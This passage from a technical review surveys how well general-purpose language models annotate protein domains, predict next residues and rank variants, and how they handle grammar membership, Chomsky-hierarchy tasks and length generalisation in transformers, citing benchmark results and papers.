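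The models placed the domains fairly accurately. The researchers scored placement by dividing the number of residues that the predicted and reference domains share by the number they cover together. For example, a reference domain at residues 11 to 110 and a prediction at 21 to 120 share 90 residues and cover 110, which gives 0.82. For correctly named domains, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.86 and Neon averaged 0.80.

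Other labels were less reliable. The three stronger models found all 74 annotated helices that cross a cell membrane, but predicted 82 to 87 because they split some long ones in two. They also predicted such helices in 12 to 15 of the 60 shuffled proteins. Those predictions aren't necessarily wrong, since a random sequence can contain a stretch that would be stable in a membrane.

These scores measure agreement with specialised software, since the reference labels come from InterPro, a service that matches sequences against Pfam and similar databases. Comparing a chatbot with InterPro on the same proteins would therefore be circular. Anyone can already get InterPro's matches for a new sequence, and EMBL-EBI's *InterPro 110.0 and InterProScan 6* (September 2026) describes a rebuilt version and an added AI model, InterPro-N. A chatbot that agrees with InterPro on 39 of 45 proteins offers no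 obvious gain for routine domain naming.

### Proteins with newly published structures

Models are less able to answer from recall when few people have described a protein. Mungall and Joachimiak collected 12 proteins whose structures became public from August 2026 and had no close match among older structures. The models had to identify what each protein does. Fable 5.2 got 5 fully right and another 2 partly right, Opus 5.5 got 4 fully and 1 partly right, and Neon got 2 fully and 1 partly right. Most of the correct answers were for proteins from large, well-studied families.

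Even here, recall is hard to exclude. Fable 5.2 correctly identified one plant protein as a probable deubiquitinase, an enzyme that removes a small protein tag from other proteins, but a preprint describing the family had appeared eight months before the structure. Another weakness is that the only graders were two instances of a Claude model. They didn't know which model had written each answer, and they agreed on 32 of 36 grades.

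The models also labelled each residue as helix, strand or neither. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon labelled 76%, 73% and 69% of residues correctly, and Opus 4.6 labelled 54%. Giving every residue the most common label in its protein would score 57%. Accurate labels didn't guarantee the right function. On one protein that is almost all helix, Fable 5.2 labelled 82% of residues correctly but then assigned the protein to the wrong enzyme family. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that recall explains the recent successes with full three-dimensional structures.

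### Predicting the next amino acid

Having a model continue a sequence tests more directly what it knows about sequences. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, did this with 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 Pfam families of unknown function. None of the families has a solved structure or more than three papers, so a model can't have learned much about them from text. Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model the part before the cut, scored the first amino acid it wrote, and repeated the test on a shuffled copy. Both versions contain the same amino acids, so the gap in accuracy between them shows what the model gets from their order.

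Fable 5.2 correctly classified 54% of real proteins and 9% of shuffled ones. The table compares it with other general-purpose models and with protein language models, which are trained only on protein sequences.

| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein model, reads left to right | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein model, reads left to right | 27.7 |
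| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose | 8.9 |
| ESM-2 650M | Protein model, trained on both sides | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 0.9 |
| Five GPT models | General-purpose | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Two Gemini models | General-purpose | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Seven open-weight models | General-purpose | 0.0 to 1.9 |

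The GPT models ranged from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the Gemini models were 2.5 Pro and 4 Carbon, and the open-weight models included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two highest-scoring models, both Claude models, predicted residues about as well as dedicated protein models or better. No other vendor's model showed a clear signal.

The score for ESM-2, a widely used protein model from Meta, is misleadingly low because the model was trained to predict hidden residues from the sequence on both sides but was given only the left side. With both sides, its gap rises to 34.6 points, though that task is easier than the one Fable 5.2 was given.

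Mungall and Joachimiak repeated the test on a subset of the questions and got a similar but weaker result. At high effort, Fable 5.2 scored 41.2% on real proteins and 11.8% on shuffled ones, and Opus 5.5 scored 19.1% and 7.4%. Neon and Opus 4.6, which they ran only at low effort, showed no difference. Fable 5.2 scored 58.8% on the identical questions in Tu's test. Mungall and Joachimiak suspect that random sampling of answers and the extra context in their calls lowered their scores, but they didn't test this.

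### Ranking variants against protein language models

Protein language models can also judge a changed residue without any labelled examples. For a protein $x$ with amino acid $a$ at position $i$, the usual score for replacing it with $b$ is

$$s = \log p(x_i = b \mid \text{rest}) - \log p(x_i = a \mid \text{rest})$$

If the model gives aspartate a probability of 0.60 at some position and asparagine 0.02, the score for that change is ln(0.02/0.60) = −3.4, which suggests that the change is harmful. At a position where the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08, the score is only −0.2. A protein language model would therefore probably detect many of the catalytic changes that Mungall and Joachimiak introduced, because catalytic residues rarely vary within a family. But the score alone does not show what the residue does, and turning it into a label such as "inactive kinase" requires a cut-off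 or a trained classifier. Nobody has run a protein language model on their enzymes, so it is unknown how much of the task needs a general-purpose model.

The closest head-to-head comparison is PG-LLM, a benchmark that Arora, Chen and colleagues posted in July 2026. According to Mungall and Joachimiak, thirteen general-purpose models each received a protein's original sequence, a description of the laboratory experiment and a list of variants to rank, without tools, structures or alignments of related proteins. Of the 276 tasks, 217 came from ProteinGym, the standard collection of such experiments, and 59 from recent studies. The best general-purpose model beat most of the specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised predictor.

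Those sequence-only predictors are a fairly weak baseline. The usual measure is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. A model that ranks five variants correctly, except for putting the second-best last, scores 0.4. The best protein models that work from a single sequence score about the same. *Permuted Evolutionary Tuning Improves Protein Language Modeling for Variant Effect Prediction* (Shoer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM-2 averages 0.414 on ProteinGym's substitutions. Continuing the training of another model, ProtT5, on sets of related proteins raised its average from 0.397 to 0.432. The gain was much larger for variants with inserted or deleted residues, from 0.215 to 0.491.

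The language models in PG-LLM also received a description of the experiment, including whether the laboratory measured, say, binding or stability, which a sequence-only predictor can't use. A language model's training data may also have included text about the protein, which is a reasonable advantage in practice but makes the result weaker evidence that the model can interpret a sequence. Tu mentions a test in which GPT-6 Astra ranked variants of the human enzyme SOD1 about as well as ESM-2 did, although GPT-6 Astra has almost no next-residue signal on obscure proteins. SOD1 is heavily studied because mutations in it cause some inherited cases of the nerve disease ALS. Published findings, together with general rules about which amino acids resemble each other, could explain much of the model's performance on SOD1.

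The advantage of specialised protein models seems to come largely from their data, since some use much the same design as a chatbot. *No Generation without Representation* (2026) describes Proust, a protein model that can generate sequences as a chatbot generates text. The paper presents Proust as a way to combine the strengths of generative models and models that fill in hidden residues. On a set of viral proteins, Proust's predictions from sequence alone come close to those of methods that also use structure.

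### Why did the newest models improve?

Protein sequences in the training data are the best-supported explanation for the newest Claude models' performance. The gap between real and shuffled proteins is part of Tu's evidence. He also added 90 smaller families and found that the latest Claude models did better on families with more known members, as protein language models do. The signal appeared even in families with no papers, so the models are unlikely to have learned it from writing about proteins. Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen also tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff, and shared less than half their residues with any earlier relative. The latest Claude models still predicted them, so they had learned patterns that carry over to new proteins, even if they also memorised some sequences.

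All of this is inference from the models' behaviour. Mungall and Joachimiak say they have no information about how the models were trained and draw no conclusion. Other large models are also trained on web pages but show almost no signal, which points to something particular about Claude's training data, although the sequences may still have entered it along with ordinary web pages.

Scale alone is a poor explanation for the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models of late 2026 on general tasks, but its gap was 1.1 points. Within the Claude family, the gap rose from 0.9 points in Opus 4.6 to 8.9 in Opus 4.7, stayed near that level, then rose to 14.9 in Fable 5.1 and 27.4 in Opus 5.5. Outsiders don't know how large these models are, so scale may well have helped them learn from protein data once they had it.

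Longer reasoning helps in some cases but can't explain the difference between model generations. In the enzyme test, Opus 4.6 wrote a median of 19,921 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 2,548 for Fable 5.2. In the domain test, Opus 4.6 wrote a median of about 14,190 and Fable 5.2 about 704, yet Opus 4.6 did far worse. The evidence on whether more reasoning helps a single model is mixed. In Mungall and Joachimiak's test, raising the effort setting took Fable 5.2 from 25.0% to 41.2% on next-residue prediction, but Tu found that answers without reasoning were just as accurate.

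Protein data may not explain all the results, because Neon did well on the enzymes without any detectable next-residue signal. This suggests that models can identify proteins in two ways. Textbooks describe the important motifs of kinases, so a model that reads letters accurately could find them using what it learned from text. The obscure families have no textbook description, and on those the models ranked in the same order as in next-residue prediction. Fable 5.2 named 8 of the 15, Opus 5.5 named 3, and Neon and Opus 4.6 named none. This explanation is a guess from four models and 15 proteins, and it doesn't account for why Neon named 20 of the 45 ordinary proteins and Opus 4.6 only 7.

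Next-residue prediction misses some of what a model can do with proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory tests in which proteins the models designed using reasoning and code showed evidence of binding to five targets. To separate the effects of data, scale and reasoning, a developer would have to train the same model with and without protein sequences and run both versions on the same annotation tests.

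## Can a language model tell whether a string obeys a grammar?

Language models from 2025 and early 2026 could often tell whether a string obeyed a grammar when the grammar was small and the string short, but their accuracy fell towards chance as either grew. Grammar membership is a cleaner test than classifying DNA or proteins because a program can label every string and generate new grammars, and a tester can make the questions harder by adding rules or lengthening the strings.

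A model cannot recall the answer for a grammar it has not seen. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models on strings from randomly generated grammars. They prove that $n$ intermediate symbols and $t$ letters allow at least $2^{n^3+nt-2n}$ different grammars of the type they used. With five of each, that is at least $2^{140}$, or about $10^{42}$, so any particular grammar is very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. That data may well have covered parsing methods, so the test measures whether a model can apply a known method to a new case.

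Recall can make a large difference on problems of this kind. In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), models had to construct finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings. The models answered every factual question about automata correctly and solved 84–90% of the problems that were already public, but they solved only 21–59% of newly written problems, which may also have been harder.

### How a program checks a string

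A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a standard example with two rules, $S \to aSb$ and $S \to \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty string. Starting from $S$, the rules can produce $aSb$, then $aaSbb$, then $aabb$. This grammar generates every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, these strings are nested brackets.

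The standard way to check membership is the Cocke–Younger–Kasami algorithm, or CYK. It needs a grammar in which every rule turns a symbol into either two symbols or one letter. Leaving out the empty string, the example becomes

$$S \to AB, \quad S \to AT, \quad T \to SB, \quad A \to a, \quad B \to b$$

For each stretch of the string, the program records which symbols can produce it. It starts with single letters and works up to the whole string, trying every way to cut a stretch in two. For aabb, the table looks like this:

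| Stretch | Positions | Cuts to try | Symbols that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | | A |
| b | 3, 4 | | B |
| aa | 1–2 | a+a | none |
| ab | 2–3 | a+b | S, from AB |
| bb | 3–4 | b+b | none |
| aab | 1–3 | a+ab, aa+b | none |
| abb | 2–4 | a+bb, ab+b | T, from SB |
| aabb | 1–4 | a+abb, aa+bb, aab+b | S, from AT |

S can produce the whole string, so the program accepts it. In abab, S can produce each half, but no rule joins one S to another, so the program rejects it.

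This short string needs 10 cuts, and a string of length $n$ needs $(n^3-n)/6$. In the worst case, the program compares each cut with each of the $G$ rules, so the work grows in proportion to $G \times n^3$. With 500 rules, that product is 0.5 million for 10 symbols and about 62 million for 50 symbols, roughly six times the exact number of comparisons. A computer does this in a fraction of a second, but a language model has to write out its steps as text. According to theoretical results that Petty and colleagues cite, a transformer needs at least on the order of $G \times n^{1.7}$ reasoning steps, or about 390,000 for 50 symbols if constants are ignored. These are worst-case figures, and many strings need far less work because most of their substrings can't be produced by any symbol in the grammar.

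Checking a string against many useful grammars also takes much less computation. *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers* (2026) notes that general methods are too slow for most practical purposes, which led computer scientists to develop restricted grammars that a program can parse in time proportional to the string's length. For example, a program can check whether brackets match by reading the string once and keeping a stack of the brackets that are still open.

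### Accuracy on unseen grammars

Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules of each of the two types. For each grammar they collected valid and invalid strings of 1 to 50 symbols. The prompt contained the whole grammar and one string, and the model could reason freely before answering yes or no. They ran the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025.

| Model (tested in 2025) | Class-balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
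|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% | 0.575 |
| o4-mini | 59.2% | 0.581 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% | 0.444 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | 0.485 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 48.8% | 0.309 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 48.7% | 0.343 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 47.9% | 0.296 |

A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.333, so the three small open models probably gave the same answer almost every time. GPT-4.1 mini and nano called nearly every 50-symbol string valid, while GPT-4.1 called most strings invalid.

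Several models did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy dropped quickly once strings reached somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. On grammars with close to 500 two-symbol rules, all eight models, including o3, performed at or below chance. Even these grammars are far smaller than those of common programming languages.

### From parsing to guessing

The models usually identified the right method. In one answer, GPT-4.1 mini correctly derived a five-symbol string by applying the same rule three times in a row. On harder questions, the models often stopped using this method. The distilled DeepSeek model, for example, checked whether a 22-symbol string contained a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. The string didn't contain it, so the model answered "no", which was correct by chance.

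To measure how common this was, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the answers of the three GPT-4.1 models by method. GPT-5 agreed with human judges on 83% of 62 test answers. The share of answers that attempted a full derivation was highest for very short strings and fell quickly as strings got longer, as the models turned to rules of thumb based on features such as the string's length.

The number of reasoning tokens also peaked early, at around a tenth of the models' limits, and then fell as strings got longer, although properly parsing a 50-symbol string would take much more text than parsing a 10-symbol one. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, but their token counts followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues infer that they too had started to guess. The counts are good evidence that these models didn't carry out the full procedure on long strings, but we can't tell from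 them what the models did instead.

Fine-tuning on labels didn't significantly improve either Gemma model. Petty and colleagues trained the models on 80 grammars, with the correct yes or no as the only target, and tested them on 20 others, using five random seeds. They conclude that the models' problem wasn't misunderstanding the question, and they suggest training on full derivations. This is plausible because a label doesn't show the steps that lead to it. But both models are very small and had started at chance, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger model could learn.

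### Random strings and near misses

The invalid strings in this test were easy to reject. Petty and colleagues drew letters at random and kept the strings that the grammar couldn't produce. A random string often contains a pair of neighbouring letters that never appears in a valid string, so a model could reject many of these strings without a full parse. Early rejection might also explain some of the short reasoning on long strings, but if it were the main cause, accuracy should not have fallen.

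The lengths of valid and invalid strings don't match either, because some grammars can't produce valid strings of every length. A model can then use length as a shortcut, much as it can use GC content for DNA. A model working from the prompt alone can't know how length relates to the label in the test set, but one that has seen labelled examples could learn it, so Petty and colleagues intend the test for zero-shot use only. Their code can also make near misses, which are invalid strings created by slightly changing valid ones, but they left those out because the models already did so badly. On those, o3 would probably have scored lower than its 70.4%.

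Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, invented small programming languages for a robot on a grid and replaced keywords such as "loop" with meaningless strings like "v_xkqm". They put the grammar in the prompt and asked models to judge whether programs with up to ten levels of nesting were valid. The invalid programs were near misses, with errors such as mismatched delimiters or illegal nesting. On 200 programs, half of them valid, the open model Qwen3-235B got 92% right, DeepSeek-V3.2 86%, GPT-5-mini 83.5% and GPT-5.2 75%. Two smaller Qwen3 models scored 47% and 51%, about chance.

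These scores, published in April 2026, are much better than o3's of a year earlier, even though the invalid strings were harder to spot. The newer models may be better at this, but the grammars are also far easier. They have about a dozen rules, and explicit delimiters mark where each block begins and ends, so a reader can check a program in one pass. The best model wasn't the newest or most expensive. Li and colleagues argue that the meaningless keywords hurt performance badly, but in their own comparison, where one model had to write programs, the share of valid programs was only slightly lower with meaningless keywords (21.5%) than with ordinary ones (24.5%).

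Length matters even for plain brackets. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, strings of 2 to 500 brackets and asked whether they were properly nested. They also tested parity, addition and looking up an item in a list. They fitted the share of correct answers with

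$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\, e^{-n/\nu}$$

where $p_0$ is the accuracy on the shortest inputs, $p_\infty$ the level it sinks to, and $\nu$ the length over which it decays. If a model starts at 100%, sinks to 50% and has a $\nu$ of 100, it will get 68% right at 100 symbols and barely more than 50% at 500. Larger models had a larger $\nu$, but it grew more slowly than model size. On addition, the task they report in most detail, $\nu$ rose from 26 to 364 numbers while the parameter count grew 47-fold. These are small models distilled in early 2025, so the curves probably say more about the shape of the decline than about where it begins for current systems.

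### Harder kinds of rule

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by how much memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need a fixed amount, and context-free languages need a stack. Context-sensitive languages, such as the strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, need a workspace that grows with the input. Recursively enumerable languages may need unlimited memory, and recognising them takes a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

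*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks across these levels. Many answers include details of the computation. In one task, the model has to simulate a machine that checks whether "abba" reads the same in both directions, and report the number of steps, the final state and two counts of marks on the tape. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right, so these percentages aren't comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The study came out in April 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier.

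| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, non-deterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 10.3% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
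| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

(A deterministic language is one that a stack machine can check without ever having to choose between moves.)

Dong and colleagues report that scores fall steadily up the hierarchy and drop sharply between context-free and context-sensitive languages. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fit that description fairly well, but o3 and GPT-5 did worst or nearly worst on deterministic context-free tasks, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular ones. Each level has only 15 to 29 tasks by the paper's count, so one task moves a score by 3 to 7 points. The level of the language seems to matter less than the length and detail of the task. o3 had the best overall average, reported as 27.8%, although the scores and task counts for the separate levels imply about 26%.

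Dong and colleagues mainly argue that the model is limited by computation rather than ability. They sampled up to 32 answers per task from DeepSeek V3.1 and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. The share of solved tasks rose from 12.5% with one answer to 39.1% with 32. It grew by about 5 percentage points with each doubling and showed no sign of levelling off. They estimate that passing 90% would take more than 10,000 answers per task.

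This is weak evidence of ability. Only a checker that already has the correct answer can pick it out of the 32, and some of the extra successes may be lucky guesses at a state and a few small numbers. Taking the most common answer as the model's choice gave only 17.4% accuracy, and on regular languages it did worse than a single answer.

The claim about efficiency is better supported. Ordinary programs solved these tasks in under a millisecond, while o3 took between 21 and 77 seconds on average, depending on the level, and was usually wrong. Dong and colleagues also used DeepSeek V3.1 to grade wrong answers. It gave most models high marks for understanding the terms and lower marks for applying the transition rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models understand the rules but make mistakes when applying them, for example by losing track of the current state. This agrees with what Petty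 and colleagues saw in short answers, but DeepSeek V3.1 solved only 12.5% of the tasks itself, so its grading is doubtful.

### Learning the rules from examples

A model can also learn a language from sample strings without seeing the rules. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning a model on up to 1,024 valid strings with putting the strings in its prompt. They tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used the AUC to measure how well the probabilities a model gave to strings separated new valid strings from copies with one symbol added, deleted or replaced, without asking the model to classify them.

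After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model family scored above 0.99, where chance is 0.5. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen models. Larger models didn't always do better, since Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model outscored its 12-billion-parameter one. Learning from the prompt also depended on the alphabet and worked worst with tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining. The choice of alphabet affected fine-tuning much less.

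Fine-tuning succeeded here and failed for Petty and colleagues, probably because Ghosh and colleagues' models each had to learn the rules of only one fixed grammar, while Petty and colleagues' Gemma models had to learn a procedure that works for any grammar. When Ghosh and colleagues tested their models on languages with one to five changed rules, both methods did well only on the closest language, and fine-tuning lost its advantage.

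Their near misses may also be easier to spot than they look. In the grammar they print, every string is made of short groups of digits such as 987, 65 and 123. Changing one digit usually breaks a group, so a model could notice most errors from a few neighbouring digits without learning how the groups combine. The rules also never lead back to the same symbol, so nesting has a fixed maximum depth.

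In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) drew random languages that a three-state machine can recognise. Each prompt contained one string of 30 symbols, with a 1 or 0 after each symbol to show whether the string up to that point was in the language. The model had to supply the last mark. Simple baselines show how far local patterns can go. The 6-gram baseline finds earlier occurrences of the last five characters and predicts the character that most often followed them.

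| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the more common mark | 68.9% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% |
| Trying every three-state machine | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024), best language model | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, told that a three-state machine made the marks | 96.7% |

With a plain prompt, every language model scored below the 6-gram, and the small Qwen model scored above GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt can't compete with even very primitive methods. But when the prompt described the kind of machine and asked GPT-5 to reason, it matched the exhaustive search to within the error expected from 30 languages. o3-mini improved from 74.7% to 92.4% when the prompt presented the machine as a house with connected rooms. So these models could carry out the search on 30 symbols, but they needed the prompt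 to indicate what to search for. The better prompts helped less on a second task, completing a string so that it belongs to the language, where GPT-5 reached at most 87.5% and the 6-gram 91.7%.

### Newer models

There are few results from 2026 models, and the most recent come from a related task. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on simulating 116 random Turing machines. The prompt gave seven steps for computing one move. A program checked the tape after every move and stopped the run at the first mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the four, did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 moves onward.

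If that figure is the share of runs still free of mistakes, an error rate of only 2.3% per move would produce it. At that rate, a model would almost never complete a CYK table with a few hundred entries correctly, even if it worked through the table instead of guessing. Written reasoning also takes up output space needed for the answer. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 used many hidden tokens to keep track of open brackets, which limited the length of the strings the researchers could test reliably.

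None of these studies tests GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 on grammar membership. Fable 5.2's results on enzymes suggest that it can find a single changed letter in a long sequence, but parsing takes many steps that depend on one another. Petty and colleagues have released their generator, so a tester could give these models new grammars, along with strings of any length that almost obey them. The tester would have to switch off code execution, because a model that can run code can write a parser.

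## Why do transformers fail on longer sequences, and does pretraining help?

In the grammar tests, chat models became less accurate as strings got longer. The transformer architecture is probably part of the cause, because small transformers trained on a single simple language often fail in the same way. Pretraining on text makes some of the operations they struggle with much more reliable, but in experiments so far it seems mostly to have raised the length at which models fail.

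### How attention loses track of one symbol

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. A program needs only one bit of memory to do this, which it flips whenever it reads a 1.

Suppose the last position of a transformer attends equally to all $n$ symbols, so its output is the share of ones. Flipping one symbol changes that share by $1/n$, which is 0.1 for a string of 10 symbols and 0.001 for a string of 1,000. The share still determines whether the number of ones is even or odd, since in the longer string 0.500 means 500 ones and 0.501 means 501. But the feedforward network that follows has to turn 0.500 into "even", 0.501 into "odd" and 0.502 into "even" again, reversing its answer a thousand times as the share goes from 0 to 1. A network with fixed weights can't keep adding reversals as strings get longer.

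*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) shows that giving some positions more attention than others doesn't help enough. With fixed weights, attention scores stay within a fixed range. If they lie between −2 and 2, for example, one position can receive at most about 5% of the attention in a string of 1,000 symbols, and about 0.05% in a string of 100,000. Hahn proved that, for any fixed number of layers, exchanging one symbol changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the string length $n$. The vectors for an odd and an even string therefore move closer together as the strings grow, and the model's predictions approach chance.

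The proof assumes that the network's size and weights stay the same as the input grows, and that its output is a smooth function of the final vector. It also concerns confidence more than accuracy, because a model that gives the right class a probability of 0.5001 still classifies correctly. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy, and shows that layer normalisation can bring its error measure arbitrarily close to zero. The practical question is whether training finds such a transformer.

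Hahn has a stronger result for an idealised transformer in which each attention head picks exactly one position. Fixing a small share of the symbols can attract all the heads, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols. Parity depends on every remaining symbol, so this transformer cannot compute it on long enough sequences. It can easily recognise strings made only of ones, because a head can look for a zero and a single zero settles the question. The two tasks differ in sensitivity, meaning how often changing one symbol changes the label.

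Written reasoning removes the limit in principle. A model tracking whether the number of 1s in 1101 is odd or even can write "odd, even, even, odd", where each word depends only on the previous word and the next symbol. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard conjectures, a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for every regular language. As with the simulated Turing machines, the chain is long and every step must be right. The paper also tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 swaps between rooms. Using reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents and five solved at most one.

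### Small networks trained from scratch

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022) trained 20,910 small networks on 15 tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. The training sequences had up to 40 symbols and the test sequences 41 to 500. The table gives the best score from ten random seeds on four of the tasks. Chance is 50%, except on simple modular arithmetic, where it is 20%.

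| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network | LSTM | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular arithmetic, simple | 24.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a string | 62.3% | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicating a string | 52.8% | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 100% |

(An LSTM is a recurrent network with an extra memory cell that helps it to keep information for longer.)

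The recurrent networks' results roughly matched the hierarchy's memory requirements, but the transformer's didn't fit them at all. It failed on parity, a task at the lowest level, but scored 91.9% on sorting, a context-sensitive task that mostly requires counting. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding positions and suspect that, in long sequences, all of them produce values that didn't occur in training. Consistent with this, the first layer's activations on one task looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but quite different at 150.

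Most of these tasks required the network to produce a string, whereas the hierarchy concerns accepting or rejecting strings. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks directly as classifiers in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. Their benchmark, FLaRe, covers 18 languages, each with 10,000 training strings of up to 40 symbols and a test set of strings of up to 500. Half the strings are invalid, with about half of those generated at random and the rest as near misses.

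Every network had about 64,000 parameters. The first three columns of results show the mean of ten runs, with validation strings no longer than the training strings. The last three show the best of 40 runs, with validation strings of up to 80 symbols, which favoured models that handled longer inputs.

| Language | Transformer, mean | Recurrent, mean | LSTM, mean | Transformer, best | Recurrent, best | LSTM, best |
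|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones | 56% | 71% | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 01 repeated | 72% | 97% | 97% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Two kinds of bracket, up to three deep | 70% | 95% | 91% | 82% | 100% | 98% |
| First symbol is 1 | 98% | 80% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| More ones than zeros | 97% | 90% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| A string, a marker, the same string again | 63% | 76% | 69% | 86% | 95% | 95% |

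A recurrent state helps when a short summary of the past is enough. For brackets of two kinds nested up to three deep, the summary is the list of brackets still open, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 such lists. A recurrent network updates this summary by the same rule at every position, whereas a transformer has to recompute it from all the earlier symbols in a fixed number of layers.

The advantage reverses when the label depends on one distant symbol. A transformer can attend directly to the first symbol, while a recurrent network has to keep it through up to 500 updates. An LSTM's memory cell helps it do this.

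The only language above the regular level that any network solved perfectly was the one of strings with more ones than zeros. The recurrent networks' score of 95% on repeated strings does not show that they can copy, since a classifier can reject many random strings because the marker is missing. Similarly, their errors on binary addition were all sums in the right format with the wrong result.

### A programming language for what transformers can do at every length

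These experiments show which tasks transformers fail on, but not why. A theory should also explain why transformers do well on some languages high in the Chomsky hierarchy. Programs written in C-RASP, a small programming language, roughly match the computations a transformer can perform in the same way at every length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends C-RASP and connects it to training.

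A C-RASP program computes values for each position. It can check which symbol the position holds, count how many positions so far meet some condition, and add, subtract or compare the counts at that position. It can use positions only to refer to near neighbours, such as the symbol just before, and to track repeating patterns, such as odd and even positions.

Take the sequence m k 5 p k 7, followed by the query k. To return the symbol after the first k, a program can do the following:

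1. At each position, count how often its symbol has occurred so far. If the count is 1, mark the position as a first occurrence.
2. At each position, check whether the position just before holds a marked k. Only the 5 passes.
3. At the query, count for each symbol how many of its positions passed step 2. The count is 1 for the 5 and 0 for everything else, so the answer is 5.

The program repeats these steps for each symbol in the alphabet, so its length doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

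Returning the symbol after the last k, which is 7, is harder than returning the symbol after the first. When the model reads a k, it can't mark it as the last one, because another may follow. At the second k, a C-RASP program can determine that this is the second, and at the query it can determine that there were two, but it can't compare counts from different positions. Finding the first k doesn't require that comparison, because the number 1 is part of the program. This explanation is only an intuition, but *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) proves that no C-RASP program can return the symbol after the last k.

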